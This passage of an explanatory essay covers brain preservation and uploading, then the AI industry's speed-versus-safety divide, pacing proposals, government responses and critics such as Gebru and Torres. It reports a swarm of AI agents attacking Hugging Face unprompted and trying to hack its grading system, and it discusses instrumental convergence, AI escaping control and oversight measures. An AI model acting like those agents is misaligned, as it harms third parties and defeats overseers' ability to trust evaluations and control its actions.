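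*Less Dead* (Song, 2026) describes Nectome's current offer. The procedure now begins after legal death but must start within twelve minutes, so the company accepts only terminally ill clients who plan ahead, travel to its centre in Oregon and use medical aid in dying. It would store the whole body at −32°C. One prospective customer mentioned a price of $100,000. Clients can refuse destructive uploading, or allow it only after a thousand other people have tried and liked it. In March 2026, Nectome hoped to preserve its first clients that year. Its evidence for the new procedure came mainly from pigs, in a preprint that was not yet peer-reviewed (Future Timeline, 2026).

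Nectome's experiments support the claim that its method preserves the brain's structure well enough for someone to trace the connections. Aurelia Song, the company's founder, goes further and says it has evidence that it preserves all the information a future revival would need. Whether the preserved structure contains a person's memories in a recoverable form is unresolved, according to *Extending biostasis to pregnancy*, a 2026 paper.

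There is good evidence that long-term memories do not depend on continuous brain activity. *Structural brain preservation*, a 2024 review, points to operations in which surgeons cool patients until the brain's electrical activity stops. The patients later wake with their memories and personalities largely intact. Roundworms also kept a learned behaviour after freezing and revival in one experiment, which no independent team has repeated. But in both cases the original nervous system started working again, with its molecules still able to function, and nobody had to read the memories out of it. A preserved brain will never restart by itself, so its owner also needs future scientists to be able to interpret what they see in it.

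### What specialists expect

Three surveys have asked specialists how likely this is to work. *What are memories made of?* (Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie, 2025) surveyed neuroscientists, including some experts on the physical basis of memory. McKenzie and colleagues surveyed the biostasis practitioners whose views on personal identity appear above. *Physician estimates of the feasibility of preserving the dying for future revival* (Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie, 2026) surveyed American doctors recruited through an online platform. McKenzie works for a brain-preservation charity and Kendziorra runs a company that preserves people, and both co-wrote all three surveys.

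| Group and date | Respondents | What they judged | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuroscientists, 2024 | 312, of whom 230 finished | Whether an emulation made from a preserved animal's brain could in theory reproduce "the long-term memory behavior of the original brain" | 40% (median) |
| Biostasis practitioners, 2025 | 22 | Whether emulation "will ever be technically able to revive any people" preserved in 2025 or earlier | 62% (mean) |
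| US physicians, 2025 | 334 | Whether "a significant amount" of the information behind memory and personality remains in a well-preserved brain, so that revival may be possible, "even in the distant future" | 25.5% (median) |

The groups answered different questions, so the gaps between their estimates do not reflect disagreement alone. The practitioners, a group inclined to optimism, had only to consider whether one revival would ever succeed. The physicians were told to assume that preservation had begun within minutes of cardiac arrest and that tests had shown the brain to be intact down to the synapses. Even so, 47 per cent of them found revival in general implausible, while 28 per cent found it plausible.

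The neuroscientists' median estimate of 40 per cent assumed that modellers had a map of the individual animal's brain but recordings only from other members of its species. The median rose to 62 per cent when the question added recordings from the same animal before its death, which suggests how much they think a static structure leaves out. About 70 per cent agreed that long-term memory lies mainly in the pattern and strength of connections, but they did not agree on which features of a synapse store it. The median was 41 per cent on the easier question of whether anyone could decode at least some memories from a preserved brain, but the answers clustered around 10 and 75 per cent. The survey's response rate was only 12 per cent among memory experts and 7 per cent among other neuroscientists.

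A customer's own chance of revival would be lower than any of these figures, because the questions left out much of what could go wrong. As a made-up example, if emulation from a perfectly preserved brain has a 40 per cent chance of working, technicians have a 50 per cent chance of preserving the brain well, and a well-preserved brain has a 50 per cent chance of staying safe until the technology exists, the chance of revival is 10 per cent.

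The median respondent among the neuroscientists also gave even odds of emulating a roundworm by about 2045, a mouse by 2065 and a human by 2125, with a 10 per cent chance of emulating a human by 2075. They answered in 2024, before PATHFINDER and the lower cost estimate for the mouse, and they may have been too pessimistic about mapping. But mapping the brain's wiring faster would not show how that wiring functions. Someone who is forty in 2026 would be 139 in 2125. To be uploaded, that person would probably need to be well preserved, to live much longer than people do now, or to see neuroscience speed up greatly, which is one of the things benefit-focused technophiles want from AI.

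## The divide in the AI industry and in politics, 2014–2026

Dario Amodei began his career as a biologist, looking for better treatments for major diseases, including some that had affected his family. He moved into AI in 2014 because he thought it would eventually speed up that work more than anything else could. By 2016 he was also studying its dangers. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) recalls a "haunting" question about whether to work in the field at all. He later co-founded Anthropic, now one of the leading AI companies.

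Other founders had similarly mixed motives, so the transhumanists' argument about speed and safety spread to people who could afford to build the technology, and later to politicians.

### Musk, Page and the founding of OpenAI

On 28 April 2026, Elon Musk told a jury in Oakland, California, that AI "could kill us all" and that OpenAI existed because of an insult. Fortune (2026) reports that he was suing the company, which he had helped found, for betraying its original non-profit mission.

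Musk testified that he had asked Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, what would happen if AI wiped out all humans. According to Dawn's *Musk says OpenAI owes its takeoff to his connections*, Page answered that this would be fine as long as AI survived, and called Musk a "speciesist" for caring more about humans than about AI. The word implies that preferring one's own species is a prejudice, like racism. Musk said he then asked himself what the opposite of Google would be. Aaj TV's *Key takeaways from Musk's testimony at OpenAI trial* gives his answer as "an open-source nonprofit". He recruited the researcher Ilya Sutskever to OpenAI, and told the jury that Page never spoke to him again.

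Musk had a reason to tell the story this way, because his case depended on OpenAI's original purpose. Courthouse News reports that OpenAI's lawyer described "a tale of two Elons" and said Musk had known in the early years about plans for a for-profit arm. Musk also argued that AI would be safe only if it wasn't controlled by anyone trying to make money from it. He later acknowledged that his own AI company, xAI, is run for profit, according to Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026).

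The physicist Max Tegmark heard Musk and Page argue and described the quarrel in his book *Life 3.0* (2017), long before the lawsuit. In his account, Page defended digital life as the natural and desirable next step in cosmic evolution and accused Musk of speciesism. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), evidence from before the trial also indicates that Musk and Sam Altman agreed in 2015 to build AI more safely than Google and Facebook would. But nobody can test Musk's claim that OpenAI would not exist without the insult, and Altman has credited Yudkowsky with a critical part in the decision to start OpenAI.

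Distrust of one AI company repeatedly led to the founding of another. Musk and Altman started OpenAI because they did not trust Google. As The Economist recounts, some of OpenAI's staff later came to fear that it cared more about the opportunities than the dangers, and left to found Anthropic. Musk later started xAI. Each founder could argue that starting a careful company was better than leaving the field to careless ones, but each new company also gave the others another competitor.

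### The open quarrel of 2022–2023

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, began on social media in 2022. Guillaume Verdon, who posted as "Based Beff Jezos", used thermodynamics to argue for speed. Living things and economies capture energy and use it to grow, and Verdon thought the laws of physics favour whatever does this best. He concluded that people should help intelligence and civilisation expand, and that free markets would find the way better than any central authority. Even if he is right about the physics, it does not follow that the result would be good, since a tumour also captures energy and grows.

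The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen gave more ordinary reasons. In June 2023 he attacked what he called the AI-risk "cult", arguing that evolution gave living things a drive to survive and compete, but that AI is only code and has no such motives. In October he published "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto", which lists Beff Jezos first among its "patron saints". Andreessen wrote that slowing AI down would cost lives that AI could have saved, and he called this a form of murder.

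This is a harsher form of Max More's argument from ageing. It leaves out the people AI might kill, so it depends on Andreessen's earlier claim that there is nothing to fear. Bostrom had already answered that claim with his example of a calculating machine, which needed neither malice nor a survival instinct to be dangerous.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, answered the manifesto in November 2023 with an essay, "My techno-optimism". He agreed that technology had done enormous good and that delaying it usually does a lot of harm. But he thought AI differed from earlier inventions because it might produce minds that surpass human ones. He proposed "d/acc", in which the *d* stands mainly for defence. He argued that people should ask whether a technology makes attacking or defending easier before they speed it up, and that they should develop the defensive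 kind first. His examples included better vaccines, cleaner indoor air and more secure software.

Buterin's proposal resembles the "differential technological development" that transhumanists had recommended twenty years earlier, but he added a political reason for it. People who can easily protect themselves have less need for a powerful government, so a libertarian who fears regulation can still support d/acc. The plan is weakest against superintelligence, since better vaccines and software might not stop a machine more intelligent than the people who designed them. Buterin hoped that closer links between brains and computers would eventually let humans share in superintelligence.

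OpenAI's statements from the same year don't fit either camp. *Planning for AGI and beyond* called the benefits too great for society to give up AGI forever, but promised that the company would operate as if the risks were existential. OpenAI planned to release gradually stronger systems so that people could learn from each one and would not have to get everything right at the first attempt. In May, its *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) went further, suggesting that the leading developers might agree to limit how much AI capability could grow each year, and that an international authority might inspect the largest projects.

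### AI as saviour and AI as successor

Andreessen and Page could both recommend building AI quickly but would disagree about whether the outcome was good. Andreessen wants AI to save human lives, so a future without humans would be a failure by his own standard. By Musk's account, Page would accept such a future if the machines survived. Moravec had already called intelligent machines humanity's progeny, and e/acc's founding principles include having no special allegiance to biological life.

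Some writers call people who would welcome the replacement of humans by machines "successionists". Successionists argue that if machines can think, feel and value things, it is prejudice to prefer a mind because it runs on neurons. This argument requires the machines to be conscious. If they are not, a universe full of them might contain no experience. Even if they are conscious and have good lives, that would not make it acceptable to kill the people already here.

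Someone who hopes to be uploaded partly agrees with the successionist argument. Her upload would have no biological body, so she can hardly claim that only biological life matters. But she wants her own life to continue, so warnings of human extinction will worry her, while a committed successionist will be largely unconcerned.

People might also hand over control without dying out, by letting machines make all the important decisions. Altman rejected this in early November 2026. "People should always be in control of the future," he wrote in a post that appears in ANI's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman*. A month later the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *AI #197* that many people had come out against "handoverism", his name for giving the future to AI. This did not reassure him, because he argued that once a superintelligence exists, there will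 be strong pressure to hand over control, and every known alternative looks worse in some way. If he is right, opponents of a handover have to explain how they would prevent one, and he thinks anyone who cannot should not build a superintelligence.

### What industry leaders have said about uploading

In 2018 Altman joined a list of about 25 people waiting for the start-up Nectome to preserve their brains. IBTimes UK's *Sam Altman Among 25 People on Waitlist for 'Fatal' Brain Preservation* gives his deposit as $10,000. The deposit was refundable, so it is weak evidence of how confident he was. He was more direct when he told MIT Technology Review that he assumed his brain would be uploaded to the cloud.

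Amodei briefly discussed uploading in "Machines of Loving Grace", his 2024 essay on what powerful AI could do for the world. He thought it was almost certainly possible in principle, but he expected technical and social obstacles to delay it beyond the five to ten years the essay covered, even with powerful AI. He didn't say how much longer it would take, so his view is compatible with both the neuroscientists' median estimate of 2125 and a much earlier date.

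He therefore looked mainly to medicine, rather than uploading, as an answer to death. He expected AI to produce a century of scientific progress in a decade, and thought this might double the human lifespan to about 150 years. People who lived that long might survive until medicine could keep them alive for as long as they wished. They would not need to be scanned or to decide whether a copy is the same person, but AI would have to arrive within their lifetimes.

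In January 2026 Amodei published "The Adolescence of Technology", a companion essay on the dangers of AI. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, recommended it more for its remedies than for its warnings. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes Amodei as writing that humanity was about to receive "almost unimaginable power" and might not be mature enough to use it.

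In both essays, Amodei forecasts what he calls "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", meaning a vast number of AI systems cleverer than human experts. The 2024 essay describes how these systems might cure diseases, and the later one describes how they might escape control, help terrorists, put too much power in a few hands or take people's jobs. Amodei was still hopeful, and he still thought that companies should keep developing AI.

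The mathematician Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, called this accelerationism. He particularly objected to Amodei's treatment of instrumental convergence, the theory that a capable machine with almost any goal will have reason to gather resources and resist being switched off. Amodei had replied that people who don't build AI every day underestimate how often neat theories about it turn out wrong. Haggstrom answered that if experience in the laboratory gives Amodei grounds for optimism, he should say what they are. That is a fair demand, because the difficulty of predicting AI is not a reason to expect it to be safe.

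### The calls to slow down

By the summer of 2026, many people inside the companies wanted a way to slow the whole industry. In July, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026); one copy lists 1,171 names. They included Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist of OpenAI, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic. The signatories wrote that AI might soon automate AI research, and that progress could then outpace people's ability to understand or control the results. No company or country wanted to slow down alone, and nobody had the tools to slow everyone at once. The signatories therefore asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools, but did not yet ask for a slowdown.

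Amodei did so on 12 September, giving two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). First, AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. Second, a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents, programs that act on their own over many steps, had attacked the company Hugging Face and other targets without being asked to. The agents had also tried to hack the system that was grading them. The damage was small, but Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over much of the internet. In January he had distrusted abstract theories about what AI might do, but this fear came from an actual incident.

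He proposed three steps:

1. Independent evaluators would work inside each leading company with the access of an employee, to check what it was doing and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress, with government help where the law made agreement difficult.
3. Democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone could verify it.

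Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. Evaluators come first because competitors have little reason to trust a promise to go slowly if they cannot check it.

Amodei also explained why he had seen little sense in the pause proposed in a 2023 open letter. The AI models of that time could not act coherently in the world, so he thought studying them for signs of danger would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models show the faults that researchers want to fix, and he believed an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. He may be right about laboratory research, but governments could have used the earlier pause to develop tools for pacing the industry, which, according to his own colleagues' letter, still did not exist three years later.

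*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that, in nine hours, the four biggest AI laboratories endorsed a slower pace. Altman agreed and promised to admit evaluators too, and a day later he said companies could start without waiting for new laws or exemptions from competition rules. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the essay pointed "towards the right path forward" (Yeni Şafak, *Top AI leaders back Amodei’s call to slow frontier development*), though he wanted to work out the details.

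Musk, who had signed the 2023 letter, wrote "Dario is right". But Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he added that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead hold back new capabilities from the public. This would do little about Amodei's first worry, because a company can use an unreleased model to build the next one.

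Mark Zuckerberg of Meta was less willing to support an industry-wide slowdown. ETV Bharat reported in September 2026 that he implied it was unnecessary and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns.

### The proposals of November

Amodei and OpenAI both published more detailed plans on 30 November. Amodei now wanted the US Congress to pass a law. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* lists the law's five parts: compulsory risk assessments, independent testing, evaluators inside the companies, a waiting period between models, and power for regulators to block the training or use of models that exceed certain capability levels without matching safeguards.

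The waiting period, the part aimed most directly at an intelligence explosion, would require a company to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop its successor. In an invented example, the first model takes 120 days to produce a successor, and each later model takes half as long as the one before. Without a wait, four new models would arrive within 225 days, and the intervals would keep shrinking. With a 90-day wait before each round of work, the same four would take 585 days, and no company could ever produce more than about four a year. But the rule would not stop a single model from being far more capable than the last.

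In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, proposed instead to limit how much cleverer than people superintelligence could become. The limit could rise as safety methods improved and as "human capabilities grow". They argued that even an AI with the right goals might be beyond human control if people could not understand it, and said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up control of the future. Altman admitted that this was not a natural position for him. "I love technology, and I love technological acceleration, but I love people more," he wrote, in a post that NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reprints.

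The two executives suggested basing the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A model that typically gives the correct next word a one-in-twenty chance has a perplexity of about 20, and a lower score means better prediction. OpenAI calls perplexity its closest approximation to a model's IQ. Engineers can calculate it for every new model, but it does not directly measure how well the model can plan, deceive or attack a network. OpenAI would use it alongside other tests, and would make the first limit depend on whether people can still monitor what a model is doing.

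Anthropic also delayed the main training of its next big model by at least six weeks, from November to January. On a trial basis, it required staff to wait 14 days before using a new model for research on the next one's capabilities. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) notes that smaller experiments continued, which would recover part of the lost time. Eleven days before the announcement, Anthropic had raised $81.3 billion on the stock market, giving it money to spend on further progress.

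### The answer from Washington

President Donald Trump rejected the September proposals within days. When asked about them at his golf course in Ireland, he blamed "very negative forces" for raising things that "won't happen" (Hopkins, 2026, *Elon Musk, Sam Altman, and Dario Amodei All Asked to Be Slowed*). He also thought slowing down would give China an advantage. On 14 September, he called the idea a "sick conspiracy" and said the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and clever president (Grech, 2026, *Dario Is Right*).

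Even so, on 29 September the companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House to police themselves. Amodei wrote that its recommendations were similar to his own, and he praised the White House for setting up a hotline with China for reporting incidents. The administration was therefore willing to support some safety measures, as long as they didn't force American companies to slow down. According to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), there were still no new laws or real enforcement by the end of November.

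David Sacks, the co-chair of the president's council on science and technology, defended the administration's position in the most detail. He accused Amodei of seeking "regulatory capture", meaning rules that only large companies can afford. A company with one family of models can spread the cost of audits across all its sales, but a firm that adapts many small models would have to pay for an audit of each one. Sacks also expected models to wait years for approval, as new drugs do, while China overtook the United States.

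Sacks's point about costs is strong if every model needs an audit, but weaker if the rules apply only above a high threshold of capability, as OpenAI proposed in 2023. Small models can also be dangerous, because anyone who downloads one can remove its safeguards. That is a reason to regulate more companies, which would worsen the problem Sacks raised.

Sacks shares a fear with the risk-focused technophiles. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), an article hostile to Anthropic, quotes him as saying that his biggest worry is a company training a superintelligence "to think of itself as a new species". He considers loss of control a legitimate concern but thinks Anthropic has exaggerated the evidence for it. So he opposes both machine successors and the laws Amodei wants as protection against losing control.

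Most voters became interested in AI for other reasons. The Los Angeles Times' *The AI backlash has arrived. Silicon Valley refuses to blink* (2026) reports that many of them cared about data centres in the November elections, and that people around the world worried about the economy and the environment. Lawmakers in Washington and many states were drafting rules for AI. A politician could win votes by opposing a data centre without having any view on whether a superintelligence would cure ageing or kill everyone.

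### Where the old camps stand now

People with the most extreme positions, such as Yudkowsky and Verdon, still fit the old camps. Among people between these extremes, hopes for AI are a poor guide to the policies they support. In September Amodei wrote an essay asking the industry to go more slowly. He began it by saying that his father had died of a disease that doctors learned to cure only a few years later, a story that More or Andreessen could have used to argue for haste.

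Three other beliefs now separate people more reliably: that the danger is serious, that researchers would use extra time well, and that competitors can be made to slow down too. Amodei holds all three. Sacks doubts the first and the last. Yudkowsky thinks the danger is so great that a year or two of extra work would not be nearly enough. These disagreements are mostly about facts, and people can change sides when the facts seem to change, as Amodei partly did between January and September.

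Risk-focused critics think Amodei has not changed enough. He still calls stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build AI first and because he believes it can be made safe. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz objected that Amodei gives no argument that AI can be made safe. Anthropic hopes to start a "race to the top", in which rivals copy its good practices to attract staff and customers. Mowshowitz replied that the company also encourages rivals to race towards superintelligence, and that even its best practices are "woefully inadequate". According to Ya Libnan, some employees of OpenAI and Anthropic agree with him enough to want to stop training new models.

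Business interests make it harder to infer people's convictions from their proposals. Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, point out that any of the leading companies could in theory slow down whenever it liked. All of them prefer rules that would also bind their competitors. An honest company that feared losing to a careless one would ask for such rules, but so would a dominant company that wanted to keep newcomers out.

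The companies' actions against their own interests are better evidence, and so far they are mixed. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models in September, which it said put it at a real competitive disadvantage, but it and Anthropic kept releasing advanced models during the autumn. Amodei has said Anthropic will extend its own delay if he is not satisfied with its progress on security by January.

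## How historians and critics explain the divide

Critics and scholars disagree about why one movement produced both Yudkowsky, who wants to ban superintelligence, and Verdon, who wants to speed up its development. The best-known explanation comes from the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres, a former longtermist. They stress how much the two sides have in common.

### One bundle of ideas

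Gebru and Torres use the acronym TESCREAL for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, Rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. In his version of cosmism, Ben Goertzel looks forward to uploading and to powers that religions only promised. Rationalism is the community that grew up around LessWrong, and effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and calculation to do as much good as possible. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from Gebru's research institute, DAIR, presents Gebru and Torres's paper on TESCREAL as an explanation of how AGI became a dominant goal in AI.

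In Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, Torres makes the case for treating the seven TESCREAL ideologies as one, mainly by tracing people from one group to the next. Bostrom and Yudkowsky both came from the Extropians' circle. Jaan Tallinn invested early in DeepMind and co-founded two institutes that study existential risk. Torres argues that companies pursue AGI partly for profit and partly because influential people in them hope for immortality, abundance and trillions of descendants among the stars. Torres thinks the divide opened as AGI seemed to come closer. Some who hoped for this future began to fear that AGI would destroy it, while others, such as Andreessen, thought disaster very unlikely.

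The connections among these people are real, and they explain why both camps take seriously ideas that most people find bizarre. But shared beliefs cannot explain why the camps disagree. Torres attributes the disagreement to differing views on the probability of disaster, which are not part of the bundle. Torres also counts anyone linked to more than one of the seven ideologies as a "TESCREAList", including Musk, Altman and Yudkowsky. Such a broad label is useful for finding connections but not for learning much about what any one of them believes.

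Gebru and Torres also trace the bundle to eugenics. Torres points out that Julian Huxley, an early transhumanist, was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962, and that Bostrom's list of existential risks included less intellectually talented people having more children. Modern transhumanists mostly defend each person's right to alter their own body or leave it alone, whereas many earlier eugenicists wanted to control who had children. This history is a good reason to ask whom transhumanists regard as improved, but it does little to explain the divide, because Huxley is an intellectual ancestor of both camps.

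The thesis remains influential. *Whose Safety?* (2026), a paper on anti-Blackness in AI safety, draws on it to argue that the movement promises to liberate all of humanity but that its idea of humanity leaves out Black and marginalised people. That criticism could be correct even if Gebru and Torres were wrong about the field's origins, since it depends on whose harms researchers study now.

### Shared premises and shared beliefs

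In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, an essay in Asterisk magazine, Brennan accepts that Yudkowsky and Andreessen share assumptions. Both think that human minds are not unique, that the future will soon become very strange, and that minds descended from ours should spread across the stars. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, who would look much alike to a medieval peasant because both believe in elections and free speech. But Brennan thinks Torres wrongly treats everyone who holds one of the seven beliefs as holding them all, since an effective altruist, for example, can worry about AI without wanting to become posthuman.

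Torres fears that people who expect a vast future will sacrifice people alive now to protect it. Brennan replies that people who worry about AI generally expect it well before 2100, so they are not staking everything on a one-in-a-billion chance of saving distant descendants. If AI may kill everyone within 30 years, anyone has reason to worry. Brennan concludes that Torres and the longtermists disagree about facts and that "the philosophy doesn't really enter into it".

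The possible deaths of eight billion people are reason enough to take the danger from superintelligence seriously, but philosophy still affects how much people should give up to reduce it. By Bostrom's 2003 reasoning, someone who counts all future lives should accept a far longer delay in technology for the same gain in safety than someone who counts only existing people. Torres is right that longtermists have published arguments in which tiny probabilities outweigh present lives, though most of the people now campaigning against superintelligence think the danger is large and near, as Brennan correctly points out.

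They also disagree about Yudkowsky's willingness to risk nuclear war. Asked how many people could be allowed to die to prevent AGI, he answered that enough should survive to form a viable population, because there would then still be "a chance of reaching the stars someday". Brennan observes that governments have weighed the risk of nuclear war against other dangers since 1945, and that the AI moratorium that Torres supports would also need some threat of force. This is a fair defence of the treaty Yudkowsky proposes, but it doesn't cover his answer, which sets no limit on deaths except that the species must survive.

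### Whether the cautious also want humanity replaced

Torres has since argued that the risk-focused camp also wants posthumans to replace humanity. The argument appears in *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics*, a Truthdig review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Torres objects that the book's title leaves out a condition. In a 2024 report, Yudkowsky and Soares's organisation, MIRI, said that it would be tragic never to build machines smarter than people, and that humanity should build them "only once we know how to do so safely".

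Torres then distinguishes terminal extinction, in which our species dies out, from final extinction, in which it dies out without leaving posthuman successors. Torres argues that Yudkowsky and Soares care only about preventing final extinction.

The MIRI report shows that the group wants superintelligence eventually, but the evidence that they don't care about our species is mostly things Yudkowsky said in conversation. He told the computer scientist Stephen Wolfram that he wasn't worried about being replaced by a better organism, only that the replacement might not be better. He also said that if sacrificing all of humanity were the only reliable way to create godlike beings who care about each other and have fun, he would ultimately do it. These remarks would surprise many readers of his book, and they put him closer to the successionists than his campaign suggests.

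But Yudkowsky added that nobody faces that choice. In another remark that Torres quotes, he saw the case for letting existing people choose eternal youth without enhancing their brains, which is hard to reconcile with a plan to eliminate them. He also mused about clearing humans off the Earth and leaving it as a park, but did not say that they should die. *What is Transhumanism?*, to which he contributed, rejects letting existing people die to make way for better ones. Contributors may not agree with every sentence of a joint document, but the document is better evidence of the movement's stated aims than an answer to an extreme hypothetical.

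Jacobin (2025) extends the charge to tech leaders from Peter Thiel to Musk, describing a worldview that "envisions humans being replaced by digital post-humans" and treats this as progress. Musk fits this description poorly because he quarrelled with Larry Page over a future without humans. He does want people to change, since his company Neuralink aims to merge brains with AI. Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman* puts Page among those not bothered by human extinction.

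Tech Policy Press' *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity* distinguishes replacing humanity with uploaded people from replacing it with AIs that were never human. It finds no sign that Thiel endorses the second. It also rejects uploading, arguing that if one of two copies of you died, you would be alive and dead at the same time. The branching view of identity avoids this contradiction by treating the copies as two people.

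If everyone chose to upload, no *Homo sapiens* would be left. Everyone would have died on a biological view of survival, but no one on the pattern view. Torres's term "terminal extinction" covers both this case and a massacre. Hoping for universal uploading may be a fatal mistake, but it is different from wanting people dead.

### Caution as a route to respectability

Mollie Gleiberman (2023), in *Effective Altruism*, a working paper from the University of Antwerp, looks at how transhumanists won support. She writes that by the late 1990s the Extropians' libertarianism and unlimited optimism had become a liability. Transhumanists began to present their goals as humanitarian in two ways, which correspond closely to the two camps.

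Some technophiles promised to save lives. Aubrey de Grey told donors that over 100,000 people a day die of causes that almost never kill the young, so helping to cure ageing would save more lives than any other work. Others promised to prevent existential risk. Gleiberman thinks the second promise worked better because of "inoculation", which means admitting a project's dangers in advance to protect it from critics. She calls effective altruism a "Trojan horse for transhumanism" because it attracted people with cheap, proven charities such as malaria nets and then led the most committed of them towards AI safety.

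Gleiberman draws part of her evidence from the grants of Open Philanthropy, effective altruism's main funder. It gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and OpenAI's products later set off an industry-wide race. It gave nearly $3 million to an MIT group that works on mapping brains, which Gleiberman calls the first step towards digital minds, and more than $8 million for anti-ageing research. It also supported the robotics researcher Pieter Abbeel in the name of AI safety, and in 2020 he co-founded a company that makes robots to replace warehouse workers.

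These grants show that money given for safety can speed up the technology, whatever the donors intended. Gleiberman argues that caution was a strategy, relying partly on a 2002 document by the sociologist James Hughes. Hughes advised transhumanists to reject their "elitist anarcho-capitalist roots" and support government action to make the new technologies safe, effective and fairly distributed. He plainly wanted to win support, but he recommended ordinary regulation and fair access rather than warnings of extinction.

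Yudkowsky's fear of superintelligence also predates effective altruism, and it led him to campaign for a halt, which is hard to reconcile with promoting AI. Leading figures were open about their hopes for the technology. Gleiberman herself quotes Bostrom saying in 2015 that it would be "a huge tragedy if machine intelligence were never developed", and Soares writing in 2018 that never building AGI would be comparable to AGI wiping people out. Ethan Zuckerman, quoted by the Berkman Klein Center (2024), thinks both doomers and accelerationists are sincere. Gleiberman's account explains how the cautious camp found money and an audience better than it explains why people became cautious.

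Gleiberman also argues that Bostrom moves from "if this happened" to "we must prepare for it" without establishing that it could happen, and so takes attention away from present harms. Her example is his 2003 statement that nobody had grounds to dismiss the possibility of superhuman machines within fifty years. Her criticism of the method is reasonable, because a possibility that nobody can rule out may still be too remote to plan for. However, Bostrom's refusal to dismiss the possibility looks sensible given the progress in AI since then.

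Hughes's politics suggest another explanation. In *The Politics and Ethics of Transhumanism*, Alexander Thomas (2024) divides transhumanists into a libertarian wing, which stresses each person's right to enhance themselves, and a techno-progressive wing, which wants the benefits to reach all of humanity. Hughes is the best-known techno-progressive. Politics seems to influence which remedy people turn to first more than how much danger they see. More and Andreessen fit the expectation that libertarians favour speed and progressives favour caution, but Yudkowsky grew up distrusting regulators and now wants an international ban.

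Thomas also suggests that anyone who judged the dangers of enhancement greater than its benefits would contradict transhumanism. That would exclude Yudkowsky from the movement, since he thinks the danger of superintelligence far outweighs its benefits at present, but he still hopes for a posthuman future. Much of the divide depends on whether people judge the technology as builders could make it now or as they might make it one day.

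### Religion without a god

Henry Farrell, the political scientist who wrote in The Economist of a "religious schism", compares the AI engineers to followers of the French utopian Henri de Saint-Simon. Two centuries ago, Saint-Simon proposed a religion of progress, with Isaac Newton as its chief saint and a 21-member council to direct the sciences, which later broke up into feuding sects. Farrell traces the present quarrel to Vinge's 1993 paper, and says that Kurzweil's followers took up the hope in it while Yudkowsky's followers took up the fear. He calls Andreessen's manifesto a Nicene creed because it uses the words "we believe" 113 times.

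Uploading invites the comparison with religion more directly. *The desire to upload*, a theology dissertation by Villegas (2023), finds that transhumanism and religions share the ideas of immortality, self-transformation and transcendence. Torres adds that cryonics offers a kind of resurrection and AGI a kind of god. But in a survey by Hughes that Villegas cites, 62 per cent of transhumanists were atheist or agnostic, while 24 per cent called themselves religious or spiritual. Villegas concludes that transhumanists' real conflict with Christian theology is over whether God intervenes in history.

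That difference helps explain the urgency on both sides. A Christian who expects God to raise the dead does not lose the afterlife by dying a century too early, but a person who hopes to upload can miss the chance for ever. This gives More a reason to hurry. Yudkowsky has a reason to stop, because no god will put things right if the engineers destroy civilisation first.

The comparison also explains some of the movement's habits, such as its interest in founders, heresies and dates, but it does not show that anyone's predictions are false. An essay from the Social Science Research Council likens warnings about AI to older prophecies of the apocalypse and concludes that they are "of less concern in the making of policy". But people have also described nuclear war in apocalyptic language, and nuclear weapons do work. Whether an AI will escape control depends on the machine and its makers, not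 on whether the warning resembles old fears. Likewise, people's long-held wish to cure ageing does not make a cure impossible.

People who badly want a prediction to come true may judge the evidence for it poorly. Their past predictions are a better test of this than their resemblance to believers. According to Torres, Yudkowsky predicted in 1996 that the singularity would come in 2021, and later expected his own team to build superintelligence around 2008 or 2010. Those failures are a good reason to distrust his dates, but they are much weaker evidence about whether a superintelligence would be safe.

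### Beliefs about history

In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) argue that the dispute over whether AGI will transform society depends more on beliefs about history than on technical facts. They call those who expect such a transformation "transformationalists" and their opponents "skeptics". Transformationalists include both optimists and pessimists about AGI, so the distinction puts benefit-focused and risk-focused technophiles on the same side.

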